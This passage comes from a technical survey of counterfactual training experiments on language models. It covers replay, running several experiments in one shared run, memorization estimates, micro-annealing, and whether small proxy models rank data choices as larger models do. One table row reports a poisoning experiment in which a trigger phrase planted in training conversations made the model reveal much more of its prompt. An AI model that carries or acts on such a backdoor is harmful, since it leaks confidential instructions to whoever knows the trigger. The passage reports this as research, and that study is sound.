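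Exam questions are harder to match to documents because they often don't name two things to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. In one experiment, they removed these documents from the stretch of training before the model learned the answer. In another, they took questions the model was about to learn and moved relevant documents from the next stretch to earlier in training. The table gives average accuracy over three replays, and guessing would score about 25%.

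| Test and model | Just learned: original text | Just learned: documents removed | Not yet learned: original text | Not yet learned: documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
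| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The researchers picked questions that the model had just got right or was still getting wrong, so almost any disturbance to training could move the scores towards 25%, the level expected from guessing. That could explain the 1B model's gains on MMLU and OpenBookQA, where its scores end near 25%, but it can't explain the gains on SciQ or the 7B model's gains on MMLU, where the scores end far higher.

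The best control for the removals would be a replay that replaces an equal amount of unrelated text, but Nadkarni and colleagues don't report one. They do show that accuracy hardly changed on all the other factual questions, but the model had known many of those answers for longer and might forget them less easily. A second search method, which used a neural network to match questions and documents, gives a partial check. For MMLU in the 1B model, it replaced slightly more documents than BM25 did, yet accuracy fell by 4 points instead of 14. However, the documents it found were shorter, so it also replaced less text.

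The search is imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents and found that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. Data-attribution methods such as influence functions can also rank documents by their predicted influence, and a replay without the highest-ranked documents can test those predictions.

### What a short replay can miss

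Replay assumes that a text's effect shows up when a model trains on it at one particular stage. Both versions of the model keep everything they learned before the checkpoint. By step 3,000 in one of the experiments on facts, five-sixths of the text the 1B model had processed was unedited, and for the 7B model that share was at least 93%. If the model had partly learned a fact from the earlier text, removing the last few documents would not undo that. Nadkarni and colleagues name earlier text as a possible reason why their edits were only partly effective, and suggest testing this by applying the recipe to longer stretches.

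Effects that build up through repetition are even easier to miss. Suppose a passage appears 256 times, evenly spread over 4 trillion tokens. A stretch of a billion tokens would usually contain no copy, so replaying it could not show the combined effect of all 256. Late replays can also miss effects because the learning rate is low, as it was during Pythia's pronoun swap. A text might strongly shape a model in the first few thousand steps but have little influence once the model has learned other patterns.

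A short replay can also exaggerate an effect that would have faded. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked a model's loss on single batches of text. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then rose back to the level of a model that had never trained on that batch. A replay that stops soon after the edited documents therefore measures the effect near its peak. Training both versions further on ordinary text and then retesting them would show how much of the difference lasts.

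### Ten experiments in one run

If studying an effect requires a full training run, several research questions can still share that run. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens with ten interventions at once, which together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The table describes the eight experiments with reported results for the 1B model. The first five repeat earlier work.

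| Experiment | Change to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | inserted questions with their answers | accuracy rose by about 1 point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144 |
| Secrets | added short secret strings to conversations | secrets made of rare tokens were the easiest to detect |
| Poisoning | inserted conversations with a trigger phrase | the trigger made the model reveal much more of its prompt |
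| Word-for-word completion | kept certain passages out of training | the model still completed 74.4% of them exactly |
| Forgetting | replaced whole batches | the loss on a batch dropped, then rose again |
| Invented facts | adjusted how often the facts appeared as training went on | the model answered 25% of questions about them |
| Mathematical reasoning | replaced 0.09% of the text with problems | the model solved some problems longer than any in training |
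| Watermarks | added random noise to the numbers that represent some tokens | the noise left a detectable trace, stronger for late text |

The other two experiments insert text that other researchers can use later. A separate group designed one of them without knowing the details of the other experiments, as a first trial of sharing a training run between laboratories.

The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken 28,800. The control took little extra training because Ai2 had already published a run with the same starting weights, data order and learning rates. Bordt and Pawelczyk only had to train its step-90,000 checkpoint for 10,000 more steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, exactly as in their own run.

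The experiments barely affected the model as a whole. Its final loss on text outside the training data was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control, and it answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51%. All five replications reached the same conclusions as the original studies. They are conceptual replications that used different models and amounts of text from the originals, so they support the direction of each effect more than its size.

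A stronger check is to run an experiment alone and compare it with the combined run. Wei and colleagues did this for the three categories of text they inserted and found matching results. Sharing a run also doesn't reduce the need for several seeds. If a run is unusual, all ten results may be affected, except where an experiment has its own comparison inside the run, such as secrets that the researchers randomly left out.

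### Do the experiments affect one another?

The saving depends on independence. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution whichever of the others are in the run. Checking this with complete runs would cost far more than the method saves, so they test it on a small scale before training begins:

1. Take a checkpoint and train it for 100 steps with the text of one experiment making up about 1% of the data.
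2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose text was absent.
3. Repeat this from the same checkpoint for every other experiment, and once more with all the inserted texts together.
4. Arrange the changes in a grid, with a row for each inserted text and a column for each outcome.

A large number in a cell whose row and column belong to different experiments means that one experiment affects the other. To decide what counts as large, the researchers continued the original training for 2,000 steps without an intervention, measured each outcome 20 times, and used the range of those measurements as the threshold. Including those 2,000 steps, the whole test needs about 3% as many training steps as the main run.

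They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interactions. It found none among the planned experiments. For example, the mathematics text raised accuracy on its own problems by 45.4 points, while changes in the other outcomes stayed within normal variation. Results were similar for a later checkpoint and for the 7B and 13B models.

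This is good evidence against strong, immediate interactions, but a 100-step test could miss slow ones. The test also covered only nine experiments, and of their 512 possible combinations it included only each experiment alone and all nine together. The one experiment left out, on word-for-word completion, requires certain passages to be absent from the start of training. The checkpoint had already been trained on those passages, so leaving them out for 100 steps would change nothing.

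The method breaks down when one experiment changes the whole corpus. If one of the ten experiments had removed 9% of all documents, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI, the other nine would have taken place in a different model from the control. It would also have been impossible to tell which experiment had changed the general benchmark scores. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend their approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small edits, and advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. For instance, the same run should not be used both to insert invented biology facts and to filter out biology papers.

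### Comparing text inside and outside the training data

Researchers can estimate memorization without any new training. Lesci and colleagues define it as the difference between how well a model predicts a passage and how well it would have predicted that passage without training on it. Researchers can observe only the first. Earlier studies estimated the second by training many models on different parts of the data, but this gives an average for the architecture, which may not fit any particular model.

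Difference-in-differences instead relies on passages that the model never trained on. In this invented example, the figures are average log-probabilities just before the model trained on a batch and at a later checkpoint:

| | Before the batch | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the batch | −2.60 | −2.20 | +0.40 |
| Untrained passages | −2.90 | −2.65 | +0.25 |
| Gap between them | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

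Training on the batch accounts for 0.15 of the 0.45 gap at the later checkpoint. The other 0.30 existed before the model trained on the batch, because the batch's passages happened to be easier to predict. An estimate from the later checkpoint alone would count the whole gap as memorization. Repeating the calculation at later checkpoints shows how quickly the effect of training fades.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without training on the batch, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. This would be false if, for example, the batch contained a lot of computer code and the model was improving faster at code than at other text. If the batch would have gained 0.35 anyway, the true effect would be only 0.05. Pythia's random shuffling makes such an imbalance unlikely in a large sample. A simple comparison at the later checkpoint requires a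 stronger assumption, that both groups were equally easy from the start.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because that would require a model that had skipped the batch. An indirect check is to compare the two groups at several checkpoints before the model reaches the batch, when their averages should rise together. Lesci and colleagues also assume that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. This holds for the passage itself, but if the model has already trained on other copies, the estimate covers only what the latest copy added.

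The measurements need little compute. Scoring 10,000 passages of 2,048 tokens at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B would take about 0.35% of the operations used to train it. But the method works only when researchers can test the model on the same items it trains on, such as passages, and compare those items with ones it hasn't trained on. Gender bias doesn't allow this comparison, because a model has only one level of bias at each checkpoint. Finding the cause of that bias still requires training a second version of the model.

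### Short runs at the end of training

Developers often need to know which data source to add in mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the second generation of OLMo, describes a method called micro-annealing. Ai2 trained the pretrained 7B model on a mixture of a small set of mathematical texts and roughly as much general web text, while steadily lowering the learning rate to zero, which is called annealing. It then tested the model and repeated the process from the same checkpoint with other texts.

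The 19 runs used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three ordinary mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each. The table shows scores on 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on MMLU, which Ai2 used to check that general knowledge had not declined.

| Added mathematical text | Tokens in the run | GSM8K sample | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | none | 28.5% | 59.8% |
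| Several sources, 35% of the mixture | 0.58 billion | 63.5% | 60.1% |
| The same sources, 12% of the mixture | 1.72 billion | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| The same sources, two copies | 0.80 billion | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| The same sources, four copies | 1.57 billion | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Problems with solutions in code | 3.17 billion | 25.0% | 60.4% |
| Similar problems rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 billion | 65.5% | 61.4% |

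With 200 questions, each mathematics score has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the differences among scores from 61% to 66% are weak evidence about the best proportion or number of copies. The 40-point gap between solutions in code and in ordinary language is far too large to be sampling error.

The pretrained model is an imperfect control because its learning rate had not fallen to zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* also reports a run that lowered the learning rate over 50 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. The MMLU score rose by 2 points, as much as in any row of the table, while the mathematics score fell by 1.5. The mathematical texts therefore explain the gains in mathematics, but the small gains on MMLU may come from the learning rate.

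Lowering the learning rate to zero has an advantage over simply stopping a short run early. Ai2 compared several peak learning rates and found that a higher rate gave a lower loss at first, but a rate half as high overtook it well after 200 billion tokens. When Ai2 then lowered the rates to zero, the difference almost disappeared. Stopping the runs before 200 billion tokens without lowering the rates would have made the higher rate look better, even though the two settings end up nearly equal.

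Micro-annealing assumes that a source that helps in a short run will also help in a longer one alongside other sources. Ai2 says the benefits persisted in the full mixture, and the 7B model's score on GSM8K rose from 24.1% to 67.5% after mid-training on a mixture that was about a fifth mathematics. This gain supports the overall selection but doesn't test whether the sources ranked the same in the full mixture as in the short runs.

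Other results in the same report give a reason for doubt, because they suggest that the value of a source depends on what accompanies it. The score on the mathematics sample rose from 28.5% to 46.0% when instructions and answered questions were added to a mixture of web and reference text, but fell from 52.0% to 46.5% when they were added to a mixture that already had more mathematics. The two mixtures in the first comparison also differed in how much code they contained.

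The measured benefit of a source may also depend on the length of the run. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses six annealing runs, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, to estimate how that benefit changes with compute. About a tenth of the text in each run comes from the field under study. The six runs total roughly 147 billion tokens, more than all 19 of Ai2's micro-anneals combined, so measuring a trend takes much more training than measuring a single point.

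### Choosing a method

The suitable method that needs the least training depends on how much of the training text the question concerns and when the effect is likely to arise. For changes to a whole corpus, none of the shortcuts replaces full retraining.

| Question | Method | Training needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a certain kind of text affect a behaviour at a given stage? | Replay | a short stretch for each condition and repeat | earlier text hides the effect, or the effect soon fades |
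| Which documents lie behind a behaviour? | Data attribution, then replay without the top-ranked documents | a short stretch for each condition and repeat | the ranking misses documents that matter |
| What do several small, unrelated changes do over a whole run? | Many experiments in one run | one run for all of them, per seed | the experiments affect one another |
| How well does a model remember a batch, and for how long? | Difference-in-differences | none, if checkpoints exist | the two groups of text would have followed different trends |
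| Which data source helps most in mid-training? | Micro-annealing | about 0.6 to 13 billion tokens per run at Ai2 | the ranking changes in a longer run or a fuller mixture |
| What does filtering or deduplicating the whole corpus change? | From-scratch pair | two complete runs per seed | too few seeds to rule out chance |

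## When do small models rank training choices as larger models do?

Researchers can train on less text by replaying part of a run or sharing it between experiments, but the model stays the same size. They can save far more compute by running the experiment on a small proxy model and applying the result to a larger target model. Whether this works depends on which part of the result has to carry over. Suppose removing duplicates raises a proxy model's benchmark score from 40% to 42%. A developer choosing between the two corpora only needs the deduplicated one to be better for the target model too. A researcher measuring how much duplicates matter also needs the 2-point gain to stay the same or change with model size in a known way. Someone forecasting the target model's actual score needs a formula that relates scores to model size.

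The ranking should be the easiest of these to preserve. Larger models usually score higher on both corpora, and the ranking stays the same unless the lower-scoring corpus overtakes the other.

### Decision accuracy

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measure how well rankings carry over by comparing training choices in pairs:

decision accuracy = pairs that the proxy and target models rank the same way ÷ all pairs

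In this invented example, four corpora make six pairs:

| Corpus | Proxy model's score | Target model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 58% |
| B | 40% | 53% |
| C | 39% | 54% |
| D | 35% | 45% |

The proxy model ranks five of the six pairs as the target model does, reversing only B and C, so its decision accuracy is 83%. Random guessing would average 50%. The ranking carries over fairly well here even though every score rises and the gap between A and D almost doubles, from 7 points to 13.

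Decision accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the developer would lose 1 point by choosing B over C and 13 by choosing D over A. Mistakes are more likely when two options perform similarly, so the wrong choices at a decision accuracy of 80% usually do less damage than that figure suggests.

### 25 corpora at 14 sizes

Magnusson and colleagues released the DataDecide suite in April 2025 to find out how often small experiments pick the right data. Its 25 corpora include Dolma, DCLM and C4, along with versions of them with some sources removed, mixed in different proportions, or filtered for quality. The researchers trained models on each corpus at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The training budget was about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest models. Only at the largest size did all three seeds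 finish training. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 per hour.

The target ranking is based on the 1B models' accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds. The ranking at 150M agreed with it on about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora. By the usual rule for training compute, a 150M run takes about 2% as much compute as a 1B run, so testing all 25 corpora at 150M takes about half the compute of one 1B run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of points. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted the target ranking as well as a finished run of a smaller model that had used the same compute.

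The average combines very different results across benchmarks. Models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target could rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions. Ranking them on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, required much larger proxy models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the 1B target models ranked corpora better than guessing.

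The pairs also differ from those in most counterfactual training experiments, which change one thing in a single corpus. C4 and DCLM, for example, have different sources and filters. DataDecide does include some pairs with a single change, such as Dolma with and without its computer code. These corpora share most of their text, so models trained on them probably have closer scores and are harder to rank than models trained on an average pair.

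### Why probabilities help

Small models often score near chance on benchmarks that larger models handle well, and their accuracy then reveals little about their training data. Suppose better data raises the probability that a model gives to the correct answer from 5% to 15%, while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the average probability it gives to correct answers rises.

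Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked the proxy models by the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, and checked whether this predicted the accuracy of the 1B models. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, decision accuracy exceeded 80% with 0.01% of the target's compute, about enough to train the suite's 10M model on a billion tokens. On the programming tests, ranking by probability gave useful predictions, while ranking by accuracy was no better than guessing because small models solve too few of the problems for accuracy to separate them.

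*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found a similar pattern in a separate set of models. Its small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their losses on the test text rose and fell with those of a 760M model as the training data changed.

However, good rankings don't show that the proxy models can answer the test questions. In DataDecide, the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, predicted the larger models' rankings about as well as the probability of the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the topic a model has trained on. This signal can be enough for choosing a corpus, but a researcher studying how a model learned to answer questions needs a model capable of answering them.

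As the small models came within a factor of ten of the target model's compute, accuracy became a better guide than probability, and on some benchmarks the rankings by probability got worse. On two mathematics tests, no measure of the small models predicted the larger models' accuracy much better than chance. The small models' rankings were over 80% correct only when the researchers also measured the larger models by probability.

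### Which benchmarks to trust

A small model can rank two corpora wrongly even if their true order is the same at every size, because each score includes some luck. If the true gap between two corpora is δ and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that one run on each puts them in the right order is

P(right order) = Φ(δ ÷ (σ × √2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The chance is 64% when the gap is half of σ, 76% when the two are equal, and 92% when the gap is twice σ. Some of the 20% of comparisons that were predicted wrongly in DataDecide must therefore reflect noise rather than real changes of order. The target ranking is uncertain too. For some corpora, the 1B models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds on most tasks, so the difference between two three-run averages could have a standard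 error of about 1.6 points.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this reasoning into a test for benchmarks:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained on different data

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints ÷ their average score

Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark, with an average of 33%, and the scores of a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the spread divided by the average, or 0.18. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the average, or 0.015, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. A second benchmark with the same average, a spread of 12 points and a standard deviation of 2 points has twice the signal but a ratio of only 6, so it is less useful for ranking.

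Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio for DataDecide models of 60M to 750M parameters had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, which is how well those models predicted the ranking of the corpora at 1B. The ratio therefore accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but the corpora also score close together on it.

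Researchers can measure noise from the checkpoints of one run without extra training, but the variation between runs matters for a comparison. To test whether checkpoint noise can be used to estimate this variation, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Researchers can therefore use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, but they still need repeated runs to establish an effect.

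Benchmark users can raise the ratio. Heineman and colleagues improved predictions by averaging scores over several checkpoints, replacing accuracy with a measure based on probabilities, and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some of the reduced benchmarks had fewer than half the original questions and still worked better than the full set.

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on both the benchmark and the set of training choices being compared. The signal depends on the two most extreme models, so one very poor corpus can raise it without making the others easier to rank. A benchmark that separates 25 varied corpora also may not separate two versions of the same corpus that differ by 1% of their documents. Before a counterfactual training experiment, comparing the noise with the smallest effect worth detecting would make more sense than relying on this ratio.

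### One learning rate for all corpora?

At each size, every DataDecide model trains with the same hyperparameters whatever its corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the choice of these shared hyperparameters can change which corpus performs better. They trained a 125M model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version, using three seeds and two similar learning rates. The original DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the deduplicated version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

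A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, a step on a batch of training text lowers the loss on test text by approximately

reduction in loss ≈ a × η − b × η²

Here a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and b measures how much of the benefit disappears because the step overshoots. Suppose one corpus has a = 3 and b = 2, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the first corpus lowers the loss by 0.28 and the second by about 0.20. With η = 1, the first lowers it by 1.0 and the second by 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

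Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the squared term almost vanishes. They tested this on 23 corpora with three model families. To find the true ranking, they tuned the hyperparameters of larger models, with up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

With the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.75. With the lower rates, it exceeded 0.92 for all three families. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. The result with the usual rates is therefore close to DataDecide's 80%, although the corpora and models differ.

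When a developer used proxy models with standard learning rates to pick the top few corpora, even the best of those could leave the target model's loss more than 0.25 above the best achievable. A loss increase of 0.25 means that the model gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on average.

Wang and colleagues criticize DataDecide because its target models also share fixed hyperparameters, so its conclusions may hold only for those settings. This objection is strong for developers, who will tune the final model to whatever corpus they choose. It is weaker for researchers studying the effect of a data change, because changing the learning rate too would mix two causes. But their result then applies to only one learning rate, and the DCLM example shows that even the sign of the effect may depend on that rate. Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate would be a useful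 check.

The remedy also suits some questions better than others. Wang and colleagues say that the ranking at a very low learning rate mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. A model that learns so slowly may never develop the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Wang and colleagues' proof covers only a simplified kind of network, and their experiments use a single pass through the data.

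### How much tuning small models need

Tuning matters even more when the intervention is a change to the architecture, because each design may need different settings. Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), argue that poor tuning is the main reason why many researchers distrust very small models. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, adjusted their methods on models of 67 and 134 million, and tested the result at 268 million. The law has the usual form, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants to be estimated:

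loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The law describes the best loss each combination of size and data can reach. If researchers try only a few hyperparameter settings, the best one they find lies above that loss by an unpredictable amount, and this noise obscures the curve. This is why the accurate fit described earlier took 256 random settings per size.

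Larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameter settings. As reported earlier, the share of settings close to the best more than tripled between 4M and 134M parameters. The number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best setting also fell with size, to about one. Other choices affected precision but not whether the law appeared. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error at the test size by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of size and data halved it.

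The long search is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion to parameters. With the compute for one 1B-parameter run, researchers can train 64 models at 134M, 1,024 at 34M or 65,536 at 4M.

As a demonstration, Lourie and colleagues asked where to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, applies them after each block of computation ("post-norm"), while most current models apply them before it ("pre-norm"). The researchers trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm models at three sizes up to 134M parameters, using about as much compute as five 1B-parameter runs. Pre-norm was easier to tune and had the better scaling law over the sizes they tested. The field had also settled on pre-norm, but only after nearly three years and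 a dedicated theoretical analysis. The researchers had to weigh several kinds of evidence to reach their answer, and because that answer was already known, predicting the answer to an open question would be a harder test.

Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed. When the data is fixed, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so the design with the lower loss is better. This no longer holds when the data changes. A model trained on news may have a higher loss on computer code than a model trained on code, yet answer questions about the news better. Lourie and colleagues expect research on data to need other techniques, so their results do little to settle the dispute between Wang and Magnusson.

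### Does the size of an effect carry over?

Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to measuring how much better one corpus is than another, not just which is better. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by automatic selection methods. They then compared the losses of small and large models on six test sets.

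The 57M models trained with 175 times less compute than the 760M models, but the two sizes' losses were generally highly correlated. The 40M models used 370 times less compute than the 760M models, and their losses still correlated well with the larger models' on four of the six test sets. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

When points lie close to a straight line, a researcher can use the difference between small models to predict the difference between large ones. But the slope of the line is unknown until someone has trained several large models, and it may differ between test sets. The ten training sets were also very different from one another, which makes a high correlation more likely. A small change to one corpus could shift the loss by less than a point's typical distance from the line.

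Small and large models that agree on average may still disagree on individual test items, which matters for tracing a single answer to its training data. As the training data changed, the two models' losses moved together for most HellaSwag items, but less consistently for SQuAD items.

Selecting individual documents seems to require larger proxy models than ranking whole corpora does. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxy models of different sizes to choose training documents for the 760M model. All the selections beat random choice by a wide margin, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy model's compute fell to a quarter of the 760M model's.

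### Predicting the score itself

A scaling law can predict that a corpus which is behind at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones, which a ranking at one size can't do. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether this helps with choosing data. For each corpus, they fitted one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy, then extended both to 1B. Most of the eight versions they tried missed the true accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while the worst missed by 65. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. The fitted curves often crossed, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

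Errors grow quickly as the distance increases. In this invented example, two scaling laws give the same loss at the largest size in an experiment but have different irreducible errors:

| Compute, relative to the experiment | 0.80 + 0.40 × C^(−0.2) | 0.60 + 0.60 × C^(−0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Measurements at up to ten times the original compute would not distinguish these curves, but far beyond that the curves lead to different conclusions. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. In the comparison of normalization layers, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible error,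 but never did if the two designs shared one.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how models' benchmark scores relate to their loss. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

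The pattern for a task can also depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models. The two studies used different model architectures and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, scores followed a trend in the earlier study but not in DataDecide, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

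Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. One comparison used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to score models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. Which corpus appeared to give better scores at the same loss depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. This is an example of how loss can fail to predict ability when the training data changes.

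Two corpora can keep their order while both scores jump, so a ranking can be reliable even when the curve is irregular. The 39% is therefore a reason for caution about predicting scores, and it doesn't contradict DataDecide's 80%.

Noise in the target model's score limits how accurately anyone can predict it. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the results of OLMo 2 13B on 30 tasks, and the errors tended to be larger on tasks where the 13B model's score varied more across its last checkpoints (correlation 0.65). If a score moves by 2 points between neighbouring checkpoints, a prediction within half a point of the last checkpoint's score is partly luck.

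The Olmicro suite is a more successful example. Ai2 fitted a trend to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models and predicted the 2.7B model's score, which was 56.5, to within 0.3 points. The conditions were favourable, because all five models share a recipe and an average over many tasks is less noisy than a score on one task. This is also only one prediction, and the 2.7B model has less than twice as many parameters as the largest of the other four. Errors on individual tasks may have cancelled out in the average.

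The same trend can't continue for long. Scores rose by about 29 points from 275M to 2.7B, roughly a tenfold increase in model size. The fitted line adds the same amount for each further tenfold increase, so it would reach about 86 at 27B and pass 100, the highest possible score, before 270B.

### How far the tests reach

Most of the evidence is for modest increases in model size. The table gives the main comparison in each study. Where a study used several proxy models, the size increase shown is from the largest one.

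| Study | What the small models had to predict | Proxy model | Target model | Ratio of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | ranking of 25 corpora | 150M | 1B | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ranking of 23 corpora | 125M | 1B | 8 |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | losses after training on 10 datasets | 57M | 760M | 13 |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | best achievable loss | 34M | 268M | 8 |
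| Heineman and colleagues | scores on 30 tasks | 3.2B | 13B | 4 |
| Ai2 | average benchmark score | 1.4B | 2.7B | 2 |

Even DataDecide's 10M models, which are over 100 times smaller than its target models, rank corpora well on several benchmarks. But no ranking in the table has a target model much larger than 1 billion parameters. By the usual rule of estimation, pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1,500 times as much compute as pretraining one of DataDecide's 1B models, which in turn took about 50 times as much as one of its 150M models.

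The tests stop there because checking a ranking requires training a model of the target size on every option. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took roughly 977,000 H100-hours, so repeating DataDecide's comparison of 25 corpora at that size, with one seed each, would cost about $49 million.

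## Which findings change with scale, and what can be inferred about frontier models?

Results from small models can rank training sets correctly without showing how strongly a cause affects larger models, and some effects are barely visible at small sizes. The Pythia paper reports such a case from a test of whether models do arithmetic better with numbers that occur often in their training text.

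### Multiplying common and rare numbers

Biderman and colleagues gave the deduplicated Pythia models multiplication problems with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. Each prompt also contained four solved problems. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and counted how often the first number had occurred in the text the model had processed so far. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most frequent tenth of first numbers and the least frequent tenth.

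| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Tests of only the 160M and 1.0B models would have suggested that frequency matters little and that its influence barely grows during training. Given its final gap, the 12B model must have solved at least 75.6% of the problems with common numbers and at most 24.4% of those with rare ones. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters can hardly do this arithmetic, and a model that fails on common and rare numbers alike shows no gap, however strongly frequency has shaped what it learned.

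Biderman and colleagues describe a marked change after step 65,000 in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. The change looks more gradual in the table, where the 12B model's gap grew at every checkpoint and had already reached 47 points by that step. The size at which the effect appears also depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, the final gap was 42.2 points at 12B but only 4.0 at 2.8B, less than the 12.2 points at 160M.

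This is a correlation, because nobody changed how often the numbers occurred. The most common numbers probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by, so part of the gap may come from easier problems. A replay with altered frequencies could separate the two explanations, but only in a model that can multiply, so a 160M model would probably show no effect.

### Which passages will the large model memorize?

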